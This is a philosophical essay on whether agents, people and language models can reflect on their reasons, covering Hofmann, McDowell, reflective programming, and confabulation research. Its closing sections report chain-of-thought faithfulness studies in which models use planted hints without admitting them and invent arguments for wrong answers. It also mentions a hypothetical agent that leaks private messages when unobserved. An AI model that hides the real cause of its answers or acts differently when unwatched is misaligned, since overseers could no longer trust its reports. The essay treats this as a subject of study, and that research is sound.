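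Hofmann's main argument is that people often lack even the potential. He calls it the argument from *entanglement*, because conscious reasoning depends on unconscious inference. Before the woman can reason from the clouds to the umbrella, she has to see the clouds, and she cannot inspect the steps by which her visual system produces what she sees. Suppose a previous owner had put tinted film on the kitchen window, so that white clouds looked dark. She would have wrongly believed that the clouds were dark. In fact the glass is clear and the clouds are dark, so she knows that they are dark, but she cannot tell by introspection which of the two cases she is in.

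Suppose that her reason for believing that the clouds are dark is that she sees that they are. To recognise this reason as a reason, she has to know that she is seeing dark clouds and not under an illusion. She learns from introspection only that the clouds look dark, which would also be true if she were looking through tinted glass. So she cannot recognise her reason, and according to U3 her belief is not a proper response to it. The same would be true of most of what people know by looking. Hofmann concludes that a requirement with this result must be wrong.

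He considers several solutions. Her husband could tell her that the glass is clear, but then seeing would depend on what other people say and would no longer be an independent source of knowledge. She could rely on her knowledge that the window is ordinary and the light is good, but she learned those things by looking or from someone else, and the requirement applies to that knowledge too.

Defenders of the requirement could also say that her reason for believing that the clouds are dark is the fact that they are dark, not her seeing it. If the clouds are dark, that is an excellent reason to believe that they are. But to use the fact as her reason, she must already know it, and therefore believe it. So it cannot be her reason for coming to believe it.

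McDowell's best reply is that being fooled in one case does not prevent a person from knowing in another. A dreamer may be unable to tell that he is dreaming, but it doesn't follow that someone awake cannot know that she is awake. McDowell describes perception as a capacity to reach positions in which a person knows that her perceptual state guarantees her belief. On this view, when the woman sees the dark clouds through clear glass, seeing them lets her know both that they are dark and how she knows it. Hofmann assumes that she would need some further reason, from introspection or elsewhere, to believe that she is seeing properly. McDowell can reject that assumption, so the argument is less decisive than Hofmann suggests.

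A more modest reply weakens the requirement. Perhaps the woman needs only to be able to *ask* whether the clouds are as dark as they look, not to answer the question. She can ask it even if the only way to answer it is to open the window. Entanglement is not a problem for this version, but it leaves Hofmann's earlier question unanswered. It is hard to see why the ability to ask a question that she never asked, and could not have answered from where she stood, should decide whether she took the umbrella for a reason.

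### Two layers

Hofmann proposes a two-layered view instead. In the lower layer, an agent responds to reasons through a competence, a learned disposition to form the beliefs and intentions that the facts support. The agent has to be aware of the fact that is the reason, but does not have to know that it is a reason. In the upper layer, the agent also knows that the fact is a reason. Hofmann thinks the upper layer is an additional achievement that lets the agent know her belief or intention is justified. He suggests more tentatively that it may matter for whether we can hold her accountable.

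Hofmann and McDowell agree that the woman acts rationally when she sees dark clouds and reaches for the umbrella, but they explain this differently. She has been caught in the rain often enough to have learned what dark clouds mean, and Hofmann says that this learned competence makes her action a response to a reason and not a lucky accident. McDowell says that it is a response to a reason as such because she can also step back and ask whether the clouds are worth bothering about.

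Hofmann and McDowell disagree about her four-year-old son, who has also learned to fetch his umbrella when the sky is dark. Suppose he leaves it behind when the sky is clear, but cannot yet understand the question of whether dark clouds are a good enough reason to take it. On Hofmann's view, the boy responds rationally to the clouds, while on McDowell's, his response is like the dog's. They can predict the same behavior from him, and neither credits him with reflecting, but they disagree about whether what he does is enough for rationality.

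An argument that goes back to Lewis Carroll also supports Hofmann. Suppose the boy's mother tells him that dark clouds are a reason to take an umbrella, and he believes her. He still has to get from "the clouds are dark" and "dark clouds are a reason to take an umbrella" to picking up the umbrella. A third belief, that these two beliefs together are a reason to pick it up, would leave him with the same problem. At some point he has to know how to move from his beliefs to the action without adding another belief. Reflection may improve that skill but cannot replace it, so it is hard to see why the skill should never be enough by itself.

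### Checking beliefs with fallible checks

In *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, Hilary Kornblith (2019) observes that most beliefs and actions are unreflective, and asks what people achieve when they do reflect. He had argued in earlier work that philosophers expect far too much of reflection. They turn to it because unreflective beliefs may be unreliable, but reflection also forms beliefs, about one's own beliefs and reasons, and psychologists have found that it often goes wrong too.

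Requiring reflection could also lead to a regress. If a belief is justified only when the believer has scrutinised it, the same is true of any belief that the scrutiny produces, such as "my evidence for rain is good". Scrutinising that belief produces another one, and so on. Nobody could finish, so nobody would have any justified beliefs.

McDowell falls back on requiring only the ability to reflect, which helps against the regress. He can say that a person must be able to question any one of her beliefs but need not have questioned them all. Similarly, someone who can count can always add one to the last number without having counted to infinity. In practice, people lose track after a few rounds of thinking about their own thinking, but a defender can reply that each round uses the same ability and that people only run out of memory.

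Reflecting on one's reasons does not necessarily make one's judgments more reliable. Suppose a loan officer makes 1,000 decisions, gets 100 wrong, and then reviews them all, with an 80 per cent chance of reaching the right answer each time. On average, she will correct 80 of her mistakes but overturn 180 of the 900 decisions that were right, which leaves her with 200 wrong decisions. If she had corrected the same 80 mistakes but overturned only 5 per cent of the right decisions, she would have ended with 65 wrong ones. Whether a fallible check helps therefore depends on how often it overturns right decisions, and also on whether it shares the faults of the original judgment. If the loan officer distrusts people from a certain postcode, she may do so again when she reviews their files.

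Reflection might still be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. Ambardekar (2024) notes that Kornblith judges ways of forming beliefs by their reliability alone, but also cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that critically examining one's beliefs was central to "real understanding". A loan officer who reviews her refusals might come to understand why a low income matters more for a large loan than for a small one, even if she makes just as many mistakes afterwards. This is a good reason to value reflection, but it gives little support to the claim that someone must be able to reflect before she can respond to a reason at all.

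Some philosophers look for a middle way. Paul Boghossian holds that to draw an inference, a thinker must *take* the conclusion to follow from the premises. It is hard to explain this without adding a belief about her own reasoning, which brings back the threat of a regress. Kornblith thinks that inference is more flexible than a mere tendency to move from one state to another. Nicholas Shea proposes an ingredient that is more than first-order but less than intellectual reflection. He draws on psychological research on *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, such as feeling unsure of a sum before finding the mistake in it. If Shea is right, a system could monitor its own reasoning without being able to identify its reasons. For instance, a loan agent might register low confidence in a refusal and ask for more documents, without representing whether income or postcode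 had made the difference.

### What this means for machines

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, distinguish three levels of agency that might make an AI system matter morally even if it is not conscious. An *intentional agent* uses beliefs, desires and intentions to set and pursue goals. A *reflective agent* can also form beliefs, desires and intentions about these attitudes, and accept or reject them. A *rational agent* can also consider whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

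Reflection on reasons draws on both of the higher levels. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes is reflective in this sense, because he has a desire about a desire, but he may never have asked whether the craving justified anything. To assess his reasons, he also needs what Long and colleagues call rational agency. Hofmann uses "rational" differently, since his lower layer is rational without reflection. Because each level adds an ability to the one below, the scheme allows for an agent that pursues goals without reflecting on them. This fits Hofmann's view well, but Long and colleagues do not argue for that view against McDowell's. They also think that many animals may have limited forms of all three levels.

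They also say that some language agents already show metacognition, citing Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft by writing its own programs and reflecting on past experiences. They do not claim that such systems have robust agency, their term for the more demanding kinds of agency. Their caution is justified, because "reflect" can mean different things. An agent that reads that its program has crashed and rewrites it is responding to a fact about the program. The crash may be an excellent reason to rewrite the program, but responding to it does not amount to considering why the agent chose that program over another.

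Hofmann concludes that animals and small children can be rational without being able to reflect. By the same reasoning, a machine could respond to reasons without reflecting on them, provided that it can be aware of facts and have the relevant competence. Philosophers who think that optimising machines cannot respond to norms would deny that it can meet these conditions. If it can, the bank's agent could weigh incomes as well as any loan officer without being able to recognise income as its reason. If an auditor changed the incomes on a thousand forms and every decision shifted sensibly, that would be good evidence of the competence but no evidence of reflection.

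If McDowell is right that responding to a reason as such requires the ability to step back, the thousand sensible decisions don't establish that the agent responds to reasons in that sense, because a well-trained creature without that ability could have made them too. The auditor would first have to find out whether the agent can step back. On either view, he needs a separate test of whether it can reflect.

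## Reactive and reflective computation

Computer scientists built programs that reflect, in a limited sense, decades before large language models existed. In this sense, a program reflects when it can examine and change how it is running, whether or not it understands anything. This is less than reflection on reasons, but it shows what a system needs to examine and change its own rules as well as follow them.

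### Programs that can change how they run

A computer often runs a program by using a second program, an *interpreter*, to carry out the instructions one at a time. The interpreter keeps one record of what each name in the program currently stands for and another of what remains to be done. These records determine what the program does next, but an ordinary program cannot access them.

Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, showed how to provide that access. His examples include a program that repairs electronic circuits and assumes that the power supply works unless told otherwise. This shortcut is sensible except when a lot depends on the answer being right, so the program needs a way to control when its reasoning uses it.

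Smith set three requirements for what he called *procedural reflection*. At any point, the program must be able to obtain a description of its own running state and alter it. It must then be able to resume running in the altered state. Finally, it must be able to examine and change the procedures that examine its running state, the procedures that examine those, and so on without limit.

He built a programming language, 3-LISP, that meets these requirements. For example, a program that calculates loan repayments might be about to use the name "rate" when it may not have a value yet. In 3-LISP, the program can call a reflective procedure, which receives both of the interpreter's records. The procedure looks up "rate", sets it to 6 per cent if it has no value, and lets the calculation continue. A reflective procedure could also discard the remaining work and resume from an earlier point, which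 is useful when a long search turns out to be hopeless.

The description has to control the program as well as match it. A log file may record every step a program takes, but editing the log doesn't change what the program does next. Smith therefore required a causal connection between the description and the running machine. He also thought that to reflect, a system must represent its own states *for itself*, and that merely containing rules its interpreter reads is not enough.

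If every examining procedure must itself be open to examination, a system seems to need an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières (1983) explains how a finite computer can run such a system. Nearly all of the levels would only be running the standard interpreter in the standard way, so the computer does not have to build them. It starts with as few levels as possible, and if the program needs access to a higher one, the computer adds it and starts again. This supports McDowell's reply to the regress in the previous section, at least in a narrow setting, by showing that a system can have the ability to examine any of its own procedures without having to examine infinitely many.

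But 3-LISP cannot judge whether a change is good. Smith pointed out that a 3-LISP program can set *x* to 3, or test whether *x* is 3, but cannot assert that *x* is 3. It can replace an interest rate without representing the old rate as wrong. Smith also took no position on whether computers really reason. His home computer could print that a friend's farm was on the west coast of Scotland, he wrote, but it "hasn't a clue" what or where Scotland is.

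### Layers of a mind

Other researchers started from what people do and asked what kinds of process a machine would need to do the same. In Minsky (2005), in *Levels of Mental Activities*, a woman named Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a car. She sprints across, and later remembers that she has an injured knee. Minsky uses the story to illustrate six levels:

1. *Instinctive reactions:* Joan turns her head at the sound.
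2. *Learned reactions:* She responds to the oncoming car as she has learned to.
3. *Deliberation:* She considers whether to cross or retreat.
4. *Reflective thinking:* She thinks back over her decision to sprint.
5. *Self-reflection:* She is uneasy about being late, which requires her to keep track of her own plans.
6. *Self-conscious reflection:* She wonders what her friends would have thought of her, and whether she lived up to her ideals.

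Reactions need only rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Deliberation needs rules with a third part, "then this will follow", so that Joan can compare possible futures before she acts. Comparing them can take a huge amount of computation, since twenty choices in a row between two options give about a million paths. But all of this deliberation may be about streets and cars, and Joan starts to think about her own thinking only at the fourth level.

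Reflection on reasons does not correspond to any single one of Minsky's levels. Joan could think back over her sprint and regret it without realising that she ran because she was worried about being late. She would need to know about her own plans to realise this, and she would need some standard for deciding whether punctuality was worth the risk.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman divides an agent's processing into three layers, which all run at the same time. A reactive layer responds directly to events, and a deliberative layer works out the consequences of possible actions. A third layer, which Sloman calls *meta-management*, monitors, evaluates and redirects the agent's own thinking. It has only partial control. For example, a grieving man may notice that he keeps thinking about his loss, decide to concentrate on his work, and find that he can't.

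In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) propose a design for artificial agents that can reflect. They start with a textbook agent, in which one component chooses actions and another scores the results so that the agent can learn. They add a reflective layer that contains models of the agent itself, other people and social norms. In its simplest form, the layer predicts the results of a proposed action and blocks the action if necessary. More advanced versions learn these models from experience, propose alternative actions, and find new ways of representing what they have learned.

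Lewis and Sarkadi give the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring decisions, and which discriminated by gender for technical jobs. They say that the tool could not correct itself because it had no way of reflecting on what it was doing. Their simplest reflective layer might have helped by blocking unfair rejections. But it could block a rejection without finding out that the applicant's gender had lowered her score, and so without reflecting on the reason for the decision.

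### Three controllers for one robot

A courier robot carries parcels from an office's mail room to its laboratory. It takes 3 minutes through the hall, 5 across the yard and 8 through the basement. The hall sometimes closes for cleaning. The programmers believe that rain makes the yard very slow, so they have set a penalty of 10 minutes for crossing it in the wet. In fact, rain adds about 1 minute. Here are three programs that could control the robot:

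```
REACTIVE(hall_open, wet):
    if hall_open: return hall
    otherwise:    return wait

PLANNER(hall_open, wet, penalty):
    list every open route with its usual time
    if wet: add penalty to the time for the yard
    return the fastest route

REFLECTIVE(hall_open, wet, penalty, log):
    choice  = PLANNER(hall_open, wet, penalty)
    without = PLANNER(hall_open, wet, 0)
    if choice differs from without:      # the penalty decided it
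        delay = average delay on wet crossings in the log
        if delay differs from penalty:
            save delay as the new penalty
            choice = PLANNER(hall_open, wet, delay)
    return choice
```

They send the robot to these places:

| Situation | Reactive | Planner | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall open, dry | hall | hall | hall |
| Hall closed, dry | wait | yard | yard |
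| Hall closed, wet | wait | basement | yard |

When the hall is closed and the yard is wet, the planner compares 15 minutes for the yard, including the 10-minute penalty, with 8 for the basement, and picks the basement. The reflective controller first makes the same choice. It then finds that it would have chosen the yard without the penalty, so the penalty was its operative reason. It checks the log, which includes some wet crossings from a week when the basement was shut, and finds that the average delay on those crossings was 1 minute. It changes the penalty from 10 to 1 and plans again. The yard now takes 6 minutes, compared with 8 for the basement, so it picks the yard.

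When the hall is open, all three controllers choose it, so someone who watched the robot only on those days could not tell which controller it had. The reflective controller can also match the planner when the hall is closed and the yard is wet. If the log had shown an average delay of 10 minutes, the reflective controller would have checked the penalty, kept it, and sent the robot through the basement. An engineer could add rules to the reactive controller so that it matched the reflective one in every row of the table. The reactive controller would then choose the yard on wet days whatever the log contained.

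The planner performs reactive computation as defined earlier, because it uses the penalty without representing or assessing the penalty's influence on its choice. It is not reactive in the ordinary sense, however. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes purely reactive agents as responding in fixed ways to predetermined conditions, and Minsky and Sloman would say that the planner deliberates.

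The third controller identifies a reason behind its choice, judges whether that reason is a good one, and changes the choice because of that judgment. So a dozen lines of code can reflect on a reason, in a very thin sense. The controller does this without privileged access, since it learns about the penalty by running the planner twice, which an auditor could also do.

The controller also cannot find a flaw in its own review procedure. Suppose a drain breaks after the penalty has dropped to 1 minute, and wet crossings start to take an extra 20 minutes. A penalty of 1 minute never changes the choice of route, so the controller never checks it again, and the robot keeps wading across the yard. A programmer could find this flaw by reading the review procedure, but the controller cannot examine that procedure, so it fails Smith's third requirement. It also reflects on only one reason, which its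 programmers chose in advance. A language model that could reflect on reasons nobody had listed would be much more interesting.

### Where a language model falls

Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network in which the calculation for each new token passes once through a fixed series of layers. Within that pass, the calculation cannot go back from the thirtieth layer to the tenth, change what the tenth layer did and run it again. Lewis and Sarkadi conclude that networks in which signals only travel forward cannot reflect, and in 2023 they described reflection as "utterly missing" from mainstream AI.

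The lack of a loop in a language model's network does not show that the model cannot reflect. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones, so they could in principle detect something about the earlier computation and correct for it. Experiments on models' activations can test whether they do. The model also runs its network again for every token, using what it has already written as input, so the whole system does contain a loop. A model's inability to inspect its weights does not matter much either, since people can reflect on their reasons without inspecting their neurons.

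Many agents now write criticism of their own output and read it back. For example, a bank's agent might draft a rejection letter, notice that it gives the applicant's income as £13,000 when the form has £31,000, and correct it. This is useful, but the agent is reflecting on a *text*, and could have found the same mistake in somebody else's letter. To reflect on the *process* that produced the text, the agent would have to consider why it rejected the applicant, and the letter may contain no trace of that. Similarly, a critic can reread his review of a rival's book and fix every clumsy sentence without realising that he panned the book out of jealousy.

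Adding feedback to a reactive system does not by itself make it reflective. Lewis and Sarkadi discuss systems in which one network produces images, such as fake photographs of faces, and another tries to tell them from real ones. The competition improves the images, but they call the design "flat" because its feedback loop never includes thinking about the process. An agent that drafts and criticises letters might be flat in the same way.

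A reasoning trace is harder to classify, because it is a text that can also help produce the decision. If a sentence in the trace leads the bank's agent to refuse a loan, the sentence has the causal connection that Smith required, and an agent that criticises it is criticising part of what produced the decision. But if the agent would have refused the loan anyway, deleting the sentence would change only the record of the decision.

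A harness can also let an agent edit a file of its own instructions. If the file includes an instruction to treat certain postcodes as high risk, the agent could process some applications with and without that line, find that the line changes its decisions, compare those decisions with repayment records, and delete the line. The courier robot's third controller does the same thing, except that the agent's instruction is in ordinary language. Training might also have left a bias against those postcodes in the model's weights, which the agent cannot edit. It could still discover the bias by experiment and write itself an instruction to counteract it, as a person might do with a prejudice she cannot get rid of.

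### The argument from optimisation

Two papers from 2026 argue that language models are the wrong kind of system to be guided by reasons at all. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that norms cannot govern a system that optimisation has produced. If this is right, a model might withdraw a judgment because withdrawing it scored well, but never because the reason for it was bad. The argument goes like this:

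1. For norms to govern a system, it must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit elsewhere can make up for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when something threatens one of these boundaries.
2. Whatever stops the system must stand outside the process it stops, and must work without reasoning.
3. Training on human feedback combines all values into a single score, which makes each of them tradeable against the others.
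4. The objective of maximising this score determines everything that the trained system does.
5. So the system has no absolute boundaries, and nothing outside the maximising that could stop it. Norms cannot govern it.

In Sarma's example of the trade-off, accuracy adds 100 points to the score, and the system will give up accuracy whenever this gains it 101 points of user satisfaction. The argument for an alarm that works without reasoning is that a monitor that reasons would need a monitor of its own, which leads to a regress like the one in the previous section. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove.

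But pulling a hand off a stove belongs to the lowest of Minsky's levels. Reflection on reasons is usually slow and often depends on inference, as when a loan officer works out from a year of figures that postcodes have been swaying her decisions. A system without Sarma's alarm might still be able to do this. Because of the regress, a reasoning monitor is not certain to catch every fault, but it can still catch many.

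The claim that the objective determines everything the trained system does is the weakest part of the argument. Developers compute rewards while they train a model. When a bank later uses the model, there is usually no reward to maximise, and the network turns text into probabilities for the next token. We can't tell from the training objective how it does this, just as a school that ranks its pupils by a single exam mark can't tell from the mark whether the top pupil understands algebra or has memorised last year's answers. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) in effect argues that critics who dismiss language models as text predictors commit the redescription fallacy described earlier.

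Sarma accepts this kind of reply for people. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but human minds do not calculate reproductive success at every step. Sarma says evolution produced mechanisms that run by their own logic, including ones that let us override our impulses. Training could likewise produce mechanisms in a network that run by their own logic. Sarma needs to show that it can't, and this does not follow from the use of a single score in training.

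Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, agree with part of Sarma's case. They argue that a trained system records only how strongly its reasons weigh, not which reasons should give way to others. But they also show that the training data do not determine what the system learns. One email agent might never disclose private messages, while another might disclose them only when nobody is checking. If both behave identically whenever they are scored in training, they get the same scores, so a description of how the developers trained the bank's agent is not enough to establish which of the two it is.

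Sarma also points to failures in real models, which flatter users, invent facts, and drop their refusals when someone words a request cleverly. These failures are good evidence that current training does not reliably produce firm boundaries. But Sarma treats similar failures in people as lapses in a capacity they still have, while treating a model's failures as proof that it lacks that capacity. Good behavior can't count in a model's favor either, because Sarma holds that outside observation can establish the absence of the capacity but never its presence.

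Sarma thinks a system either has the capacity to be governed by norms or lacks it. Chai and Railton instead treat agency as a set of capacities, such as planning and learning, each of which a system can have to some degree. On their view, even a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency. They also think neural networks can in principle acquire models of themselves and use those models to assess which of their internal processes tend to cause harm. Reflection on reasons is also better treated as a matter of degree, since an agent might be able to reflect on some of its reasons and not others.

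### The argument from sampling

Keshet reaches a similar conclusion by a different route:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have no such states and cannot regard their outputs as their own.
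5. So transformers cannot be morally responsible.

Reflection on reasons might not require moral responsibility, so only the argument's claim about transformers matters here. Keshet supports this claim partly by noting that the program draws each token at random from the network's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet says this is no more a choice than any other random event.

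If a loan agent has a 70 per cent chance of refusing an applicant, the random number that settles her case is not a judgment about her. But some computation made refusal more likely than approval, and that computation might or might not have involved weighing reasons. A developer can remove the randomness by setting the program to pick the most probable token every time, but this does not settle whether the model weighed reasons.

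Keshet extends the argument to models that reason before they answer. Some systems generate several solutions and choose the most common one, and Keshet is right that a system can count votes without recognising any of them as a reason. But a model can also write down an objection to its own plan and then change the plan. Keshet replies that the model is still producing tokens according to statistical patterns. This is true, but brain cells follow the same laws whether someone is daydreaming or weighing evidence, so we cannot tell from a description at this level which they are doing.

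Keshet also says that models learn from human text and do not sample their own outputs during training. This is true of the first stage, but developers now also have models attempt tasks and reward the better attempts. The way models first learned to predict text therefore doesn't rule out that they can assess reasons, though the later training doesn't prove that they can.

It is harder to tell whether a model's internal states mean anything to the model. Keshet compares a model to a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Smith said much the same about his home computer and Scotland. One reply is that a model, unlike a thermometer, has learned internal states that may meet the conditions for representation set out earlier. Keshet would answer that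 this still doesn't make them meaningful *to the model*. If reflection requires that kind of meaning, tests of what a model computes may never settle whether it reflects, though they can still show whether it finds and corrects the causes of its bad decisions.

### Weak responsiveness to reasons

Keshet accepts that an agent can be free even if prior causes determine everything it does, provided that it responds to reasons, but thinks language models fail this condition too. According to Sekatskaya, current models arguably already meet a weak version of it, which she takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is *weakly reasons-responsive* if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it.

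Sekatskaya's main evidence is that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. She compares this to a friend asking what you think of their mediocre novel. No fixed rule determines how much of the truth to tell, so you have to consider what your friend needs and find a compromise. Models handle many requests of this kind, and Sekatskaya thinks they could not do so without tracking people's reasons. She then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

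This is a serious challenge to Keshet's claim that models do not respond to reasons, but the standard is very low. If "recognising" a reason only means changing course when the facts call for it, the courier robot's planner recognises reasons too. It would take the yard instead of the basement if the rain stopped, yet it never examines the penalty that sends it to the basement when it rains. Tactful comments about a novel are not enough to show that a model recognises a reason in the stronger sense of representing it *as* a reason.

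A fairly simple answer to Sekatskaya's question about a model's own reasons is that a model could be excellent at working out what other people want and still have no way of finding out what led it to say what it did. If a friend messages you about his novel, you can read his hopes for it in the message or guess them from it, but the reason you praised the second chapter may not be written down anywhere.

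## When the stated reason is not the operative one

If a friend asked why you had praised the second chapter of his novel, you might say that you liked the dialogue, and believe it, when in fact you praised that chapter because it was the last one you read before you got bored. Your answer would be a confabulation, a sincere but invented explanation. The dialogue may even be a good reason to praise the chapter, though it wasn't the reason you did.

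Psychologists study confabulation by secretly influencing someone's choice or swapping its result, then asking the person to explain the choice. Researchers now do something similar with language models. In both cases, they can check the explanation against something they know about the choice.

### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of the experiments they describe, volunteers took electric shocks that grew steadily stronger. Beforehand, the experimenters gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks cause the same symptoms. The volunteers who could blame the pill for these symptoms accepted four times as much current as the others.

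When the experimenters asked these volunteers why they had taken so much, only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical volunteer said he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenters explained their theory, the volunteers usually found it interesting and thought it was probably true of other people.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of the solution, fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after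 persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause. This often gives the right answer. If a loan officer refuses a large loan because the applicant's income is low, she will probably say so, but a stranger who saw only the application would probably guess the same reason. An accurate explanation is therefore weak evidence of introspection when the real cause is also the obvious one.

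These experiments leave open the possibility that people are sometimes right about their reasons. The shock experiment compared groups, so it shows only that the pill raised tolerance on average, and some of the nine volunteers who denied its influence may have been right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, on stockings, because they are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper might know what she likes about a pair of stockings without knowing what caused her to like it.

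Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody had built an experimental programme on it. Johansson and Hall's method was to swap the result of a choice. In their original experiment, as described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, except that in three trials he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

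Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps when they happened, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some of their reasons were true only of the face they had rejected. For example, someone who picks a woman without earrings cannot have picked her for her earrings. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that people's reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.

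Johansson and Hall called this effect *choice blindness*. *Magic on the Menu* describes it outside the laboratory, in a supermarket where shoppers chose between two jams and were then given the one they had rejected to taste, from a double-ended jar. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with moral decisions and reports of medical symptoms. These studies are good evidence that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, but weaker evidence of how often people invent reasons for choices they did make.

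Choice blindness experiments also rely on people to speak up when they notice a swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people do. In their main experiment, 41 participants chose between photographs on a computer, and the computer swapped the result in 8 of 30 trials. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants picked about five in six of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that the computer had not swapped. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they identified only afterwards, as pupils do when people are surprised.

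Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the trials. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had rejected. These people were not confabulating, because they knew they hadn't made the choice they were explaining.

Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand and showed each picture for five seconds before asking for reasons, so we can't infer from their results how many people noticed the swaps in the original experiment. But the results show that a person's silence about something is poor evidence that she is unaware of it.

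### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a language model's explanations by planting a hint. They first ask it a multiple-choice question. Then they ask again and add something like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model answered A the first time and answers C the second time, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint, and calculate a rate:

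$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed to the hinted option, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{all answers changed to the hinted option}}$$

This resembles the auditor's postcode test of the loan agent. The hint is also usually a bad reason for the answer, because researchers often make it point to a wrong option.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, for example, an authority figure endorsed one of the options. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned them.

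In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per cent of the time. Some hints were cause for concern, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used hints of this kind, Claude mentioned them 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. The traces that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

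Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of their traces. They often made up arguments for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic gives the example of a question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer is fish. The model writes at length about why fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint. Checking every claim in this argument would not show a reader why the model chose fish.

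Anthropic tried to make the traces more accurate by training Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, where a model needs its trace to get the right answer. Claude acknowledged the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. The questions in the hint tests may have been too easy to show how traces work on harder problems. If a model can answer without written reasoning, its trace doesn't have to contain whatever decided the answer.

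Later results vary much more. Young tested 12 models with public weights, the newest from early 2026, using six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In these cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and model size predicted this rate poorly. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Across all models, it was 79 per cent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, and 36 per cent when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

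These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek's R1 is 75 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. Even on the same 10,276 answers, the acknowledgement rate was 70 per cent under one automated judge and 83 per cent under another procedure. So Anthropic's "one time in four" describes one model's response to certain hints, and we shouldn't generalise it to all language models. The newest models are harder to test this way because many developers publish only a summary of the reasoning trace.

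### What an omission can show

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can leave out a hint without being false. A network's computation involves a vast number of operations, and a description a few paragraphs long has to omit most of them. A trace that doesn't mention the hint may be true but incomplete, as a loan officer's account of a decision can be.

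One study of three small models found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning trace failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. Replacing each of these traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. So the models had been using at least some of the traces that left out the hint. A separate analysis found that a hint can influence an answer through a trace that never mentions it.

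This last result is important, but it doesn't make the trace a good account of the model's reasons. Suppose the hint leads the model to write a one-sided argument for fish, and the argument then leads it to answer "fish". A reader of the trace doesn't learn why the argument was one-sided, which someone would need to know to correct the model.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. If *c* of the *n* traces that led to the hinted answer mention it, that chance is

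$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

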